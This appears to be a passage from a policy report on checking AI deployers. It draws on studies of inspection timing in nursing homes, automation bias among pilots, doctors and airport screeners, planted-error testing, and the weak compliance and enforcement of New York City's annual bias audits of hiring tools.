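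The inspections still distinguished good homes from bad ones. Chen and Dillender compared patients who lived closer to a highly rated home with those who lived closer to a poorly rated one. The two groups had similar predicted death rates, but going to a highly rated home lowered the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. Even if every home temporarily improves for its inspection, the better homes can still score higher. Similarly, a yearly audit of AI deployers might rank them fairly well while overstating how good all of them normally are. A hospital could still use the ranking to choose a supplier, but a regulator applying a pass mark might pass deployers that normally fall below it.

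They also followed 14 types of citation to see whether homes fixed the problems inspectors had found. Some citations led to lasting improvements, but those with less precise criteria and lower fines had little effect. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing rules with standards, and it favours rules. But it's impossible to tell whether the vaguer criteria or the lower fines made the difference.

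While Chen and Dillender looked at the days around a visit, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, followed homes through the whole year. About 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the last one, so a home can be fairly confident that it won't be inspected in the first 35 weeks. They combined staffing with two measures of care, the use of physical restraints and of antipsychotic drugs, into an index of effort. Effort stayed high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors might return to check on corrections. It then dropped and rose again as the next inspection became likely. It rose sooner in states with shorter cycles, which suggests that homes were timing their effort to when they expected the next inspection.

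Patients' survival followed the same pattern. A one-standard-deviation increase in effort was associated with 5.4% fewer deaths, but effort varied much less than that within a cycle. Outside inspection week, it seems to have varied by no more than about 0.15 standard deviations, which would change deaths by less than 1%. Patients' predicted survival, based on their health before they arrived, didn't change over the cycle, so homes were probably not just choosing healthier people.

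Gandhi and colleagues used these patterns to build a model of how homes would behave under other timetables. It puts numbers on the trade-off between incentives and information that Varas and colleagues described in theory. With the same number of inspections each year, the results were:

| Timing | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information about quality |
|---|---|---|
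| Exactly regular | about 770 | less than 1% better than now |
| As now | 886 | – |
| Unpredictable | about 975 | 2.7% worse than now |

In simulations, making the timing unpredictable would save about as many extra lives as carrying out 10% more inspections, and it would cost very little. The simulations assume that nursing homes would react to an untried timetable as they do to the present one. The gain is also modest compared with the theoretical example in which random timing cut the number of inspections by more than half. This is partly because the present timing is already somewhat random, and partly because homes find it expensive to change their staffing quickly, so they can't take full advantage of the months when an inspection is unlikely.

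### Which findings carry over to AI

Two conditions made gaming possible in these industries, and both are common in AI oversight. First, the organisation knows roughly when the check will come. A frontier developer in Illinois will hire its own auditor every year, so it will know its audit date more precisely than a nursing home knows its inspection date.

The second is the ability to change conduct quickly. Deployers will differ in this, as wood plants differ from power plants. A hospital can put a second nurse on triage for a week or tell staff to slow down and read each case, but it can't redesign the triage screen or train 40 nurses in that time. A known inspection date is therefore likely to distort staffing and attention most, and should affect an audit of the system's design much less.

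In Gandhi and colleagues' model, about three-quarters of the effort that counts towards a nursing home's inspection result comes from the current week, so homes have a strong incentive to relax until the visit is near. This makes it more important for an auditor to sample a triage tool's logs from the whole year. The logs would show how long the nurse spent on each case and whether she ever disagreed with the tool, which is roughly what payroll data show about a home.

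The Gujarat audits are a warning for Illinois, where developers will choose and pay their own auditors. The fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor will still want next year's contract. New York City's audits of hiring tools raise the same problem. Gujarat had rules against dishonest auditors, but they achieved little until somebody rechecked the readings.

Rechecking also shows a limit of the comparison with AI. Particulate matter is a physical quantity, so two competent engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, but no instrument measures the quality of human oversight.

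An individual hospital can't rely on counting deaths either. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between death rates of 7.21% and 7.03% requires about 320,000 patients in each group. Barnett and colleagues could look for it because they had data from almost 2,000 hospitals.

Planted errors are probably the closest substitute for the engineers' rechecks. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the hospital should neither choose nor pay the person who plants them. Planted errors would still measure only whether overseers catch the kinds of error the tester thought of, whereas a satellite detects soot from any source.

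## Experiments on the people who do the checking

Either of the hospital's clauses makes a patient safer only if the nurse notices when a category is wrong. Psychologists first measured how well people do this in aviation, with simulated flights and cockpit computers. More recently, several teams have run similar experiments with doctors and chatbots.

### Following the machine

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes two errors that people make when they rely too much on a machine. In an omission error, they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction from the machine even though other information in front of them contradicts it.

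Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft. They steered with a joystick, watched gauges and a map, and had to press a button for each of 100 events. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to press. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed 3.92 of these on average, although nearly all of them knew that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right.

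The aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 without it. AI also helped overall in the 2023 knee-scan experiment that Bauer cites, raising the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias caused 45.5% of the remaining errors, but these were only about 1.6% of all diagnoses.

Other experiments have found much larger effects when the AI is often wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions came from the researchers,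 not a real product, and clinics would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

Training doesn't seem to make doctors immune to wrong advice from AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% in the other group. If the errors affected only the three cases they appeared in, the doctors who received them were right in about 62% of those cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70%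 of participants consulted ChatGPT.

The trial can't show how much of that gap was due to bias. The comparison group had correct advice on all six cases, so the other doctors would probably have done somewhat worse even if they had ignored every bad recommendation. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by including a group that got no explanations. Among its 111 medical students, misleading AI explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

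Results differ partly because researchers count acceptance of wrong advice differently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a strict measure that includes only cases in which somebody first judged correctly and then gave way to wrong advice, which leaves out people who would have been wrong anyway. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the US Military Academy with the general public, counted people who switched from their own answer to a wrong one that the AI recommended. Such switches occurred in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other, far below the mammogram figures.

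*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from real clinics, some by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment and some by doctors who hadn't. The researchers couldn't tell the two sets apart, so the doctors probably weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. But the comparison doesn't show what doctors would do with a wrong assessment, which is the case that matters for oversight.

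### Long watches and rare errors

An overseer who resists bad advice early in a shift may not do so later. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research group that studies airport security, notes that performance on a demanding monitoring task can decline within five to ten minutes. In data from real checkpoints, the share of prohibited items that busy screeners detected fell by 2% in the first ten minutes, then faster as the shift went on.

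A triage nurse has other work besides watching a screen, which could keep her alert or make her monitoring worse. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) finds that people become complacent about a machine when other tasks compete for their attention, and that practice alone doesn't fix this. Nurses in a busy emergency department face many such competing tasks.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. If a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the overseer lacks self-control, however conscientious she is. A legal duty to concentrate wouldn't help her much, but shorter shifts might.

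People also find a smaller share of the things they look for when those things are rare, and airport researchers give this as one reason screeners miss weapons. In the trials with doctors, the AI was wrong in 30% to 50% of the relevant cases. If a triage tool is wrong once in 100 cases, a nurse who reviews 50 cases every Monday will see one error every two weeks on average. She would probably catch a smaller share of the errors than the doctors did, though she would also have far fewer to catch.

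### Telling people to stay alert

The simplest way for a hospital to make its nurses "remain aware" of automation bias, as the EU's Article 14 puts it, is to tell them about it. Skitka tried this in a second experiment with 144 students, who flew the simulator alone or in pairs. All of them had the aid, and they received one of three kinds of training:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
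|---|---|
| Students may check the aid against the gauges | 3.84 |
| Students must check the aid against the gauges | 3.31 |
| Students must check, and learn about omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Only the third kind of training made a significant difference. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, which had no effect. With 32 crews for each kind of training, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from the "must check" training.

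Learning about automation bias cut commission errors by about a third, but these students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. It did not reduce omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias in novices or experts. Skitka's result is compatible with that conclusion, because learning about the bias reduced commission errors without eliminating them. A hospital would still be wise to spend an hour explaining the problem, but it shouldn't expect that to solve it.

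More specific warnings look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 doctors with AI training on six cases. Each case came with ChatGPT's recommendation, and three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

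The traffic light shows a doctor where to look, which a general reminder to be careful can't do. But it came from the average of three other language models. If all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green and the doctor may check even less than usual. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure.

### Making people take a step

A law or policy can instead require the overseer to do something before she approves an output, such as committing to her own answer before the software shows her the AI's. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions.

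*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that steps of this kind reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, and that they worked best for people who enjoy thinking hard. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that the same steps also made people follow correct advice less often, and that their overall results didn't differ significantly from those of people working without AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three such steps did not reduce bias among 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

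Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a warning and a forcing step in one experiment with 400 people. Everyone first answered difficult questions alone, then saw advice from a language model and answered again. The advice was wrong about half the time. One group saw a standing disclaimer that asked them to verify the information. Another got advice that left out the final answer, so that they had to work it out from the reasoning. On questions from a law-school admission test, the results were:

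| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Final answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 66% | 71% | 58% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | 44% | 56% | 63% |

The disclaimer was the only measure that significantly improved the balance between the two, which supports telling people to be careful. But it didn't make their answers significantly more accurate, and it didn't significantly improve the balance on a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. Leaving out the answer protected people better against bad advice on both tasks, but it also slowed them down and, on the bean task, made them less likely to use good advice at all.

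So a forcing step may only make people use the AI less. If a triage tool is right 99% of the time, using it less could easily do more harm than good. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome, so a nurse with a full waiting room will look for a way around them.

Another common requirement is a second checker. In Skitka's second experiment, pairs made as many errors as people working alone. The two students shared a screen, and the co-pilot also had arithmetic to do, so this isn't a fair test of the EU rule that two people must verify a biometric match separately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) maps out oversight of a hiring system on paper and describes a related risk that each of two official overseers might leave the job to the other.

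Mosier, Skitka and Heers varied how accountable airline pilots were for their performance in a simulator, and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more inclined to feel that way. Some pilots also reported remembering cues that had never appeared. Signing a form is supposed to make people feel responsible, but a nurse who signs a statement that she checked the vital signs may likewise believe it and be wrong.

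Required steps can also make oversight worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checking an AI's labels were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort. On this evidence, a hospital that requires a written reason only when a nurse overrules the tool would discourage overruling, and a form that takes equally long either way would be better.

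None of these experiments tested a quota, such as 50 cases every Monday, or compared a signed review with an unsigned one. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A review quota could plausibly do the same, since the fastest way to finish 50 cases is to accept the AI's output in all of them.

### Ticking boxes or testing people

A regulator who wants to know whether oversight works can ask for documents or measure performance. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe both approaches for Article 14 in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has been "made aware" of her tendency to overtrust AI and adequately trained, and that the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, researchers would record whether overseers monitoring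 the system for a set time noticed bad outputs and overrode them correctly.

The experiments above show that the first item on that checklist is flawed, since all 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial could have ticked it. The stop button is a better item, because an auditor can press it and see what happens.

Empirical tests have drawbacks as well. Langer and colleagues point out that they require money and people who know how to run experiments, and that a result from one setting may not hold in another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them, for instance after an update or a change of staff. For some duties, such as preventing unfair outcomes, experts don't agree on the right answer, so a test can't identify errors. A lack of clear standards also weakens checklists, because almost any arrangement can then pass as compliant.

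One combination they suggest is to start with a checklist and add an empirical test when the result is unclear. That would save money, but it would miss the worst case, a hospital with perfect documents and a nurse who approves everything. Testing a random share of deployers, regardless of their checklist results, would be better.

### False guns in real luggage

Most airports already test their X-ray screeners continually, using software that inserts pictures of guns, bombs and other threats into the images of passengers' bags. After the screener decides whether a bag is safe, the system shows her whether she caught or missed a fake threat and records her hit rate. At many airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

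The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* includes a study of how reliable and valid these scores are. Researchers analysed almost 1.2 million false threats that 728 screeners at one European airport had seen over four years. About 100 images per screener were enough for a reasonably reliable score, as long as the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than a tenth of them. The scores also predicted who would do well in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure the intended skill.

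The false threats also make threats less rare and give screeners regular feedback, both of which probably improve their performance. This is an added benefit if the test runs all year, but if a hospital planted errors only in the month of its audit, the result would overstate how well its nurses normally catch errors.

Hospitals would have to be more careful than airports. A planted category 4 could delay treatment for a real patient, so the software would have to reveal it before anyone acted on it, or the supervisor would have to use invented patients. Replaying old cases in a quiet office would be safest, but it would leave out the crowded waiting room, which may cause the errors.

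### Thirty out of forty

Suppose a supervisor plants 40 errors in a nurse's work and she catches 30. Her estimated catch rate is 30/40 = 75%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/40) = 0.068, so the 95% range is 75% ± 1.96 × 6.8 percentage points, or about 62% to 88%. The Wilson interval, a formula that works better for small samples, gives about 60% to 86%.

If the tool puts 100 out of 10,000 patients in the wrong category, and real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, this nurse would miss between 14 and 40 of those errors. Forty planted errors are too few to show whether she meets a required catch rate of 80%. Halving the margin of error would take 160 planted errors.

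The hospital as a whole is easier to measure. If 25 nurses face 40 planted errors each and catch 750 of the 1,000, the range for the hospital's average narrows to between 72% and 78%. A regulator judging only the hospital therefore needs far fewer planted errors per nurse than a manager deciding which nurses to retrain.

The catch rate isn't enough by itself, because a nurse who overruled the tool every time would score 100%. The supervisor also has to count how often she overrules correct outputs. If she overrules 5% of them, she changes 495 of the 9,900 correct categories to catch perhaps 75 of the 100 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

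A hospital that chose its own planted errors could game the test by making them obvious. For example, it could have the tool tell a patient in cardiac arrest to wait. Planted errors can also be easy to recognize by accident. Screeners who rated a sample of the false images that airports use judged that 24% contained visible artifacts and 26% showed unrealistic situations. A screener who learns to spot artifacts will get a high score without getting better at finding guns. The hospital equivalent might be an invented patient with no medical history and a blood pressure of exactly 120 over 80.

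Managers could also put their best nurses on duty in the test week, or cancel a session that was going badly and blame the software. An outside tester could prevent much of this by basing the planted errors on real past mistakes, spreading them over the year and reporting all of them, including those nobody scored. She would also have to keep changing the errors, since nurses could tell each other what to look for.

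### Notices to chatbot users

California's three-hourly notice to minors relies on the user, rather than a trained overseer, to act. The closest experiments tested a different message, the warning that a chatbot can be wrong.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases. After choosing a diagnosis, each student saw an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

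The warning had little room to have an effect, because the students seldom followed ChatGPT to begin with. The result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from the warning roughly halving the odds of a change to more than doubling them.

Bo and colleagues got a better result from their disclaimer, but each person answered only four questions. They warn that the effect may not last, because people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for six hours a day would see about 60 of California's notices in a month. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the same concern about standard AI disclaimers and adds that some users may take them as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

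A break reminder has a different purpose from an accuracy warning, so these results are weak evidence about its effects. A user might ignore a line about mistakes but still close the app after learning that three hours have passed. The reminder could also do harm. A lonely or suicidal teenager confiding in a chatbot might take a sudden reminder that it isn't human as a rejection, and stop talking without turning to anyone else. It could just as well prompt her to call a friend. None of the experiments above tested either possibility.

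Operators could test the notice by randomly assigning accounts to different versions of it, then comparing how long users stay and how often the chatbot refers them to crisis services. For known minors in California, they could vary the wording or show the notice more often than every three hours, but they couldn't lawfully include a group that gets no notice.

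## New York City's annual bias audits in practice

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. This audit requirement is the best-documented fixed-interval check on AI in everyday use. Researchers have searched for the audits, analysed the ones they found and interviewed the people who carry them out, and state auditors have examined the city agency that enforces the law.

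### Who has to do what

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs in the city or staff for promotion. Such a tool might score CVs or rate video interviews. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties for an employer that uses one:

- hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity
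- post a summary of the latest audit on its website
- tell candidates that it will use the tool, and what the tool assesses

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job advert or per applicant. If they are counted per tool, using one tool in violation for a full year would cost up to $547,500. Applicants can't sue under this law.

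The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the selection rates are 30% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

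US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum and requires no action on a bad result. An employer with a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, complies by posting the figure and can keep using the tool under this law. Other discrimination laws still apply, but other people have to enforce them. The city was counting on publicity to make applicants avoid employers with bad results, which would lead employers to want fairer tools. Illinois has gone further by amending its Human Rights Act to prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions as of January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

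The audit requirement applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

The law therefore covers an employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30% each, but not one that uses the same software and weights all three equally. Outsiders can't see these weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer's conclusion about whether it is covered.

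### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything missed. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both.

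Other counts exist because people count different things. At the time of the search, 267 of the employers had open jobs in New York City. Of these, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice. Consumer Reports, one of the study's partners, uses these figures in its summary, *New Research*. The share of employers with an audit is about 5% in both this subset and the full group. The 18 audits in the full group included only 13 different reports, because some employers had posted the same report as their software vendor.

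Nobody can calculate the compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 267 employers used a covered tool. The 14 audits would amount to full compliance if only 5% did, but about 10% compliance if half did.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". A missing audit may mean that the employer:

- uses no such tool
- has never heard of the law
- has decided that its tool isn't covered
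- is still looking for an auditor
- has had an audit done and is keeping it private
- has posted the audit where hardly anyone would look

They also point out that the law lets employers send the notice to applicants by email or post, which would explain some of the missing notices.

Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two sent audits that the students had missed. The last said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. These replies are weak evidence about the other 365 employers, because a company that knew it was breaking the law had no reason to write back.

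Some websites were confusing. One employer posted an audit below a long disclaimer saying the law didn't cover its tool. Others said they didn't rely solely on automated tools, which isn't enough to exempt a tool from the law.

The sample was mainly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, plus large internship providers, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses. Enforcement had also begun only four months earlier, and there were few auditors. But the study shows that publication wasn't helping applicants much. Even though the students had been trained to look, they often gave up after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages.

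### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found contained 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Several audits had far more applicants with missing information than without. The missing data can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 400 of 1,000 white applicants (40%) and 360 of 1,000 Black applicants (36%), a ratio of 0.90. Another 200 applicants didn't state their race. If all 200 are Black and the tool rejected them all, the rate for Black applicants is 360/1,200 = 30% and the ratio is 0.75. If it advanced them all, the rate is 560/1,200 = 46.7% and the ratio is about 1.17.

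Gerchick and colleagues calculated this range wherever an audit disclosed how many applicants' groups were unknown. At the low end, 70% of the ratios fell below 0.8. This deliberately extreme case assumes that the unknown applicants all belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed the same mix of groups as among the known applicants, 28% of the ratios fell below 0.8. Auditors could narrow the range by publishing how many of the unknown applicants the tool had advanced, which the law doesn't require.

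Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues read, this removed a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

Another problem is that the city lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Wright and colleagues read the rules as requiring an employer to contribute some data of its own, but readers of an audit often can't tell how much. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) reprints an audit prepared for NBC that covers over 4 million applicants. The city has about 4.3 million jobs, so most of those people presumably applied to other companies. An audit like this may describe the tool fairly well but give almost no information about how NBC uses it.

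How an employer uses a tool matters because each employer sets its own cut-off. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, that might be 12% of the men and 8% of the women, a ratio of 0.67. The audit would be accurate but of no use to a woman deciding whether to apply.

An auditor may use test data if there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports did. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. In another, every group had the same selection rate. It's hard to see what either could reveal about bias in hiring.

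### Comparing one audit with another

A yearly audit should at least show whether a tool is getting better or worse. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but found 2024 successors for only 13 of them. The employers or vendors behind the other 12 didn't necessarily break the law. Some may have stopped using the tool, and an audit from December 2023 wasn't due for renewal until after the search ended.

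Even with two reports, comparison is difficult. Some of the 2024 reports seemed to use data from the same period as the year before, which would meet the yearly deadline without examining another year of hiring. Reports often lacked a version number, so readers could not tell whether the tool had changed. Some employers and auditors also overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address.

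Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. By definition it can't exceed 1, because the most successful group is in the denominator. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share results from the same analyses. Pooling may be an innocent explanation, but four reports that share results provide less evidence than four separate analyses would.

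The two studies report different failure rates under the four-fifths rule mostly because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 23 ratios, like NBC's, would have a 1 − (377/386)^23 = 42% chance of containing at least one.

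Companies sometimes overstate these results. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when race or sex data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features weren't influenced by any biases, which a yearly calculation of a few ratios can't establish.

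### Negotiating the scope

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) trace the problems with the audits to the drafting of the city's rules. They read the 46 public comments on the last version and interviewed 17 people, mostly from firms that sell audits or related services. Vendors and hiring platforms generally complained that the law was too broad. Civil society groups asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, arguing that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the test, and interviewees who knew the drafting process blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers.

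These interviewees have a financial interest in a broader law, because a narrow one means fewer customers for auditors. But the civil society groups made their prediction before enforcement began, and 23 of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues did say they were exempt.

Once the law applied, auditors had to discuss its scope with their own clients. Many clients first asked whether an audit was worth the money. One interviewee in Groves's report said employers can always use the loophole that "there's always a human that ultimately clicks something". Strictly speaking, a human click doesn't exempt a tool whose score carries the most weight. But nobody is likely to correct an employer that believes it does, or finds it convenient to believe so.

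Employers that accepted that the law applied to them often couldn't supply the data for an audit. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor usually holds the records and has no obligation to share them. One auditor described having to be "aggressive" with a vendor to get the data, and others ran into non-disclosure agreements.

The rules specify the ratio, but Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors decide for themselves how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that gave excellent results, though the auditor would never do so. Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split, which makes any comparison between men and women meaningless.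 Some auditors guessed applicants' race from their names, which the rules prohibit.

The employer also chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform. Auditors disagreed about whether they could advise a client on fixing a tool and still be independent enough to audit it. A few early audits came from another department of the same company.

In the interviews, several auditors also said the law had made clients take an interest in how their tools worked, and one said the audit gave the whole company a single document describing its AI system. These benefits are real but modest compared with reducing discrimination in hiring. Nobody can say whether the law has reduced discrimination, because the employers whose data might show this don't have to publish comparable figures.

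### The state checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city agency had examined the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

The 17 possible breaches involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Nobody has confirmed any of the breaches, and one company could account for several of them. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so the state auditors may well have been reviewing some of the firm's own work.

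The choice of companies matters more than the difference between one and 17. All 32 came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies with published audits. So the agency checked employers that had already made some effort to comply, and none that had published nothing.

The agency relied on complaints to catch those employers. State auditors tested this by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports 12 test calls and, over two years, two real complaints. Twelve calls is a small sample. Better routing would solve only part of the problem, because an applicant who never learns that a tool rejected her won't know to complain.

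Sources disagree about whether the agency could have done more. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, state auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely tried it. The agency could clearly read company websites without waiting for a complaint. It is harder to say whether it could demand internal records showing how an employer weighs a tool's score, and those records would settle most cases.

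The agency agreed to ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential problems fully. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

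The point about resources is reasonable, but the point about evidence isn't convincing. An agency that receives two complaints and otherwise reviews only companies with published audits wouldn't find widespread non-compliance even if it existed.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and the state auditors described such actions as rare. In January 2026, DLA Piper told employers that they might now face more investigations and higher penalties. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The study would be especially useful if it counted the employers that use covered tools.

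The law also covers public employers, and the city has a similar gap in its own hiring. In a data profile on racial equity, New York City (2025) notes that there is no standard auditing process and no central public place for agencies to publish their audits.

### Why so many audits are missing

At the hospital, a missing Monday form proves a breach because everybody knows the hospital uses the triage tool. In New York City, an inspector must first find out whether the employer uses a hiring tool and how much weight it gives the score. The yearly deadline applies only after the employer has privately judged whether the law covers it. A missing audit therefore doesn't prove a breach by itself, so the law loses the main advantage of a fixed-interval check.

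One explanation for the missing audits is that few employers use tools the law covers. According to an industry report, over 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, but some of that software may only store CVs and schedule interviews. This explanation may well be right, but it is a weak defence of the law. If the drafters defined covered tools so narrowly that hardly any qualify, employers can comply without auditing the tools that worried the law's sponsors.

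Fear of lawsuits is another reason not to publish an audit. A published ratio of 0.75 gives plaintiffs evidence for a discrimination claim. If an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of being fined for not publishing, its expected fine is about $5,500 even at $547,500 a year, and a single lawsuit could cost far more. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't reply when they asked about this, but it may have stopped using the tool.

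This fear doesn't stop everyone, since about half of the audits in the later collection contain at least one low ratio. The scarcity of low ratios in the 2023 sample is weaker evidence of employers hiding bad results than it seemed. The auditors' accounts are better evidence, but they don't show how common the practice is.

Weak enforcement made both easier. Some auditors said their clients were waiting to see whether the city would fine anyone, and for at least two years those clients had little reason to stop waiting. But stronger enforcement wouldn't produce audits from employers that are really exempt.

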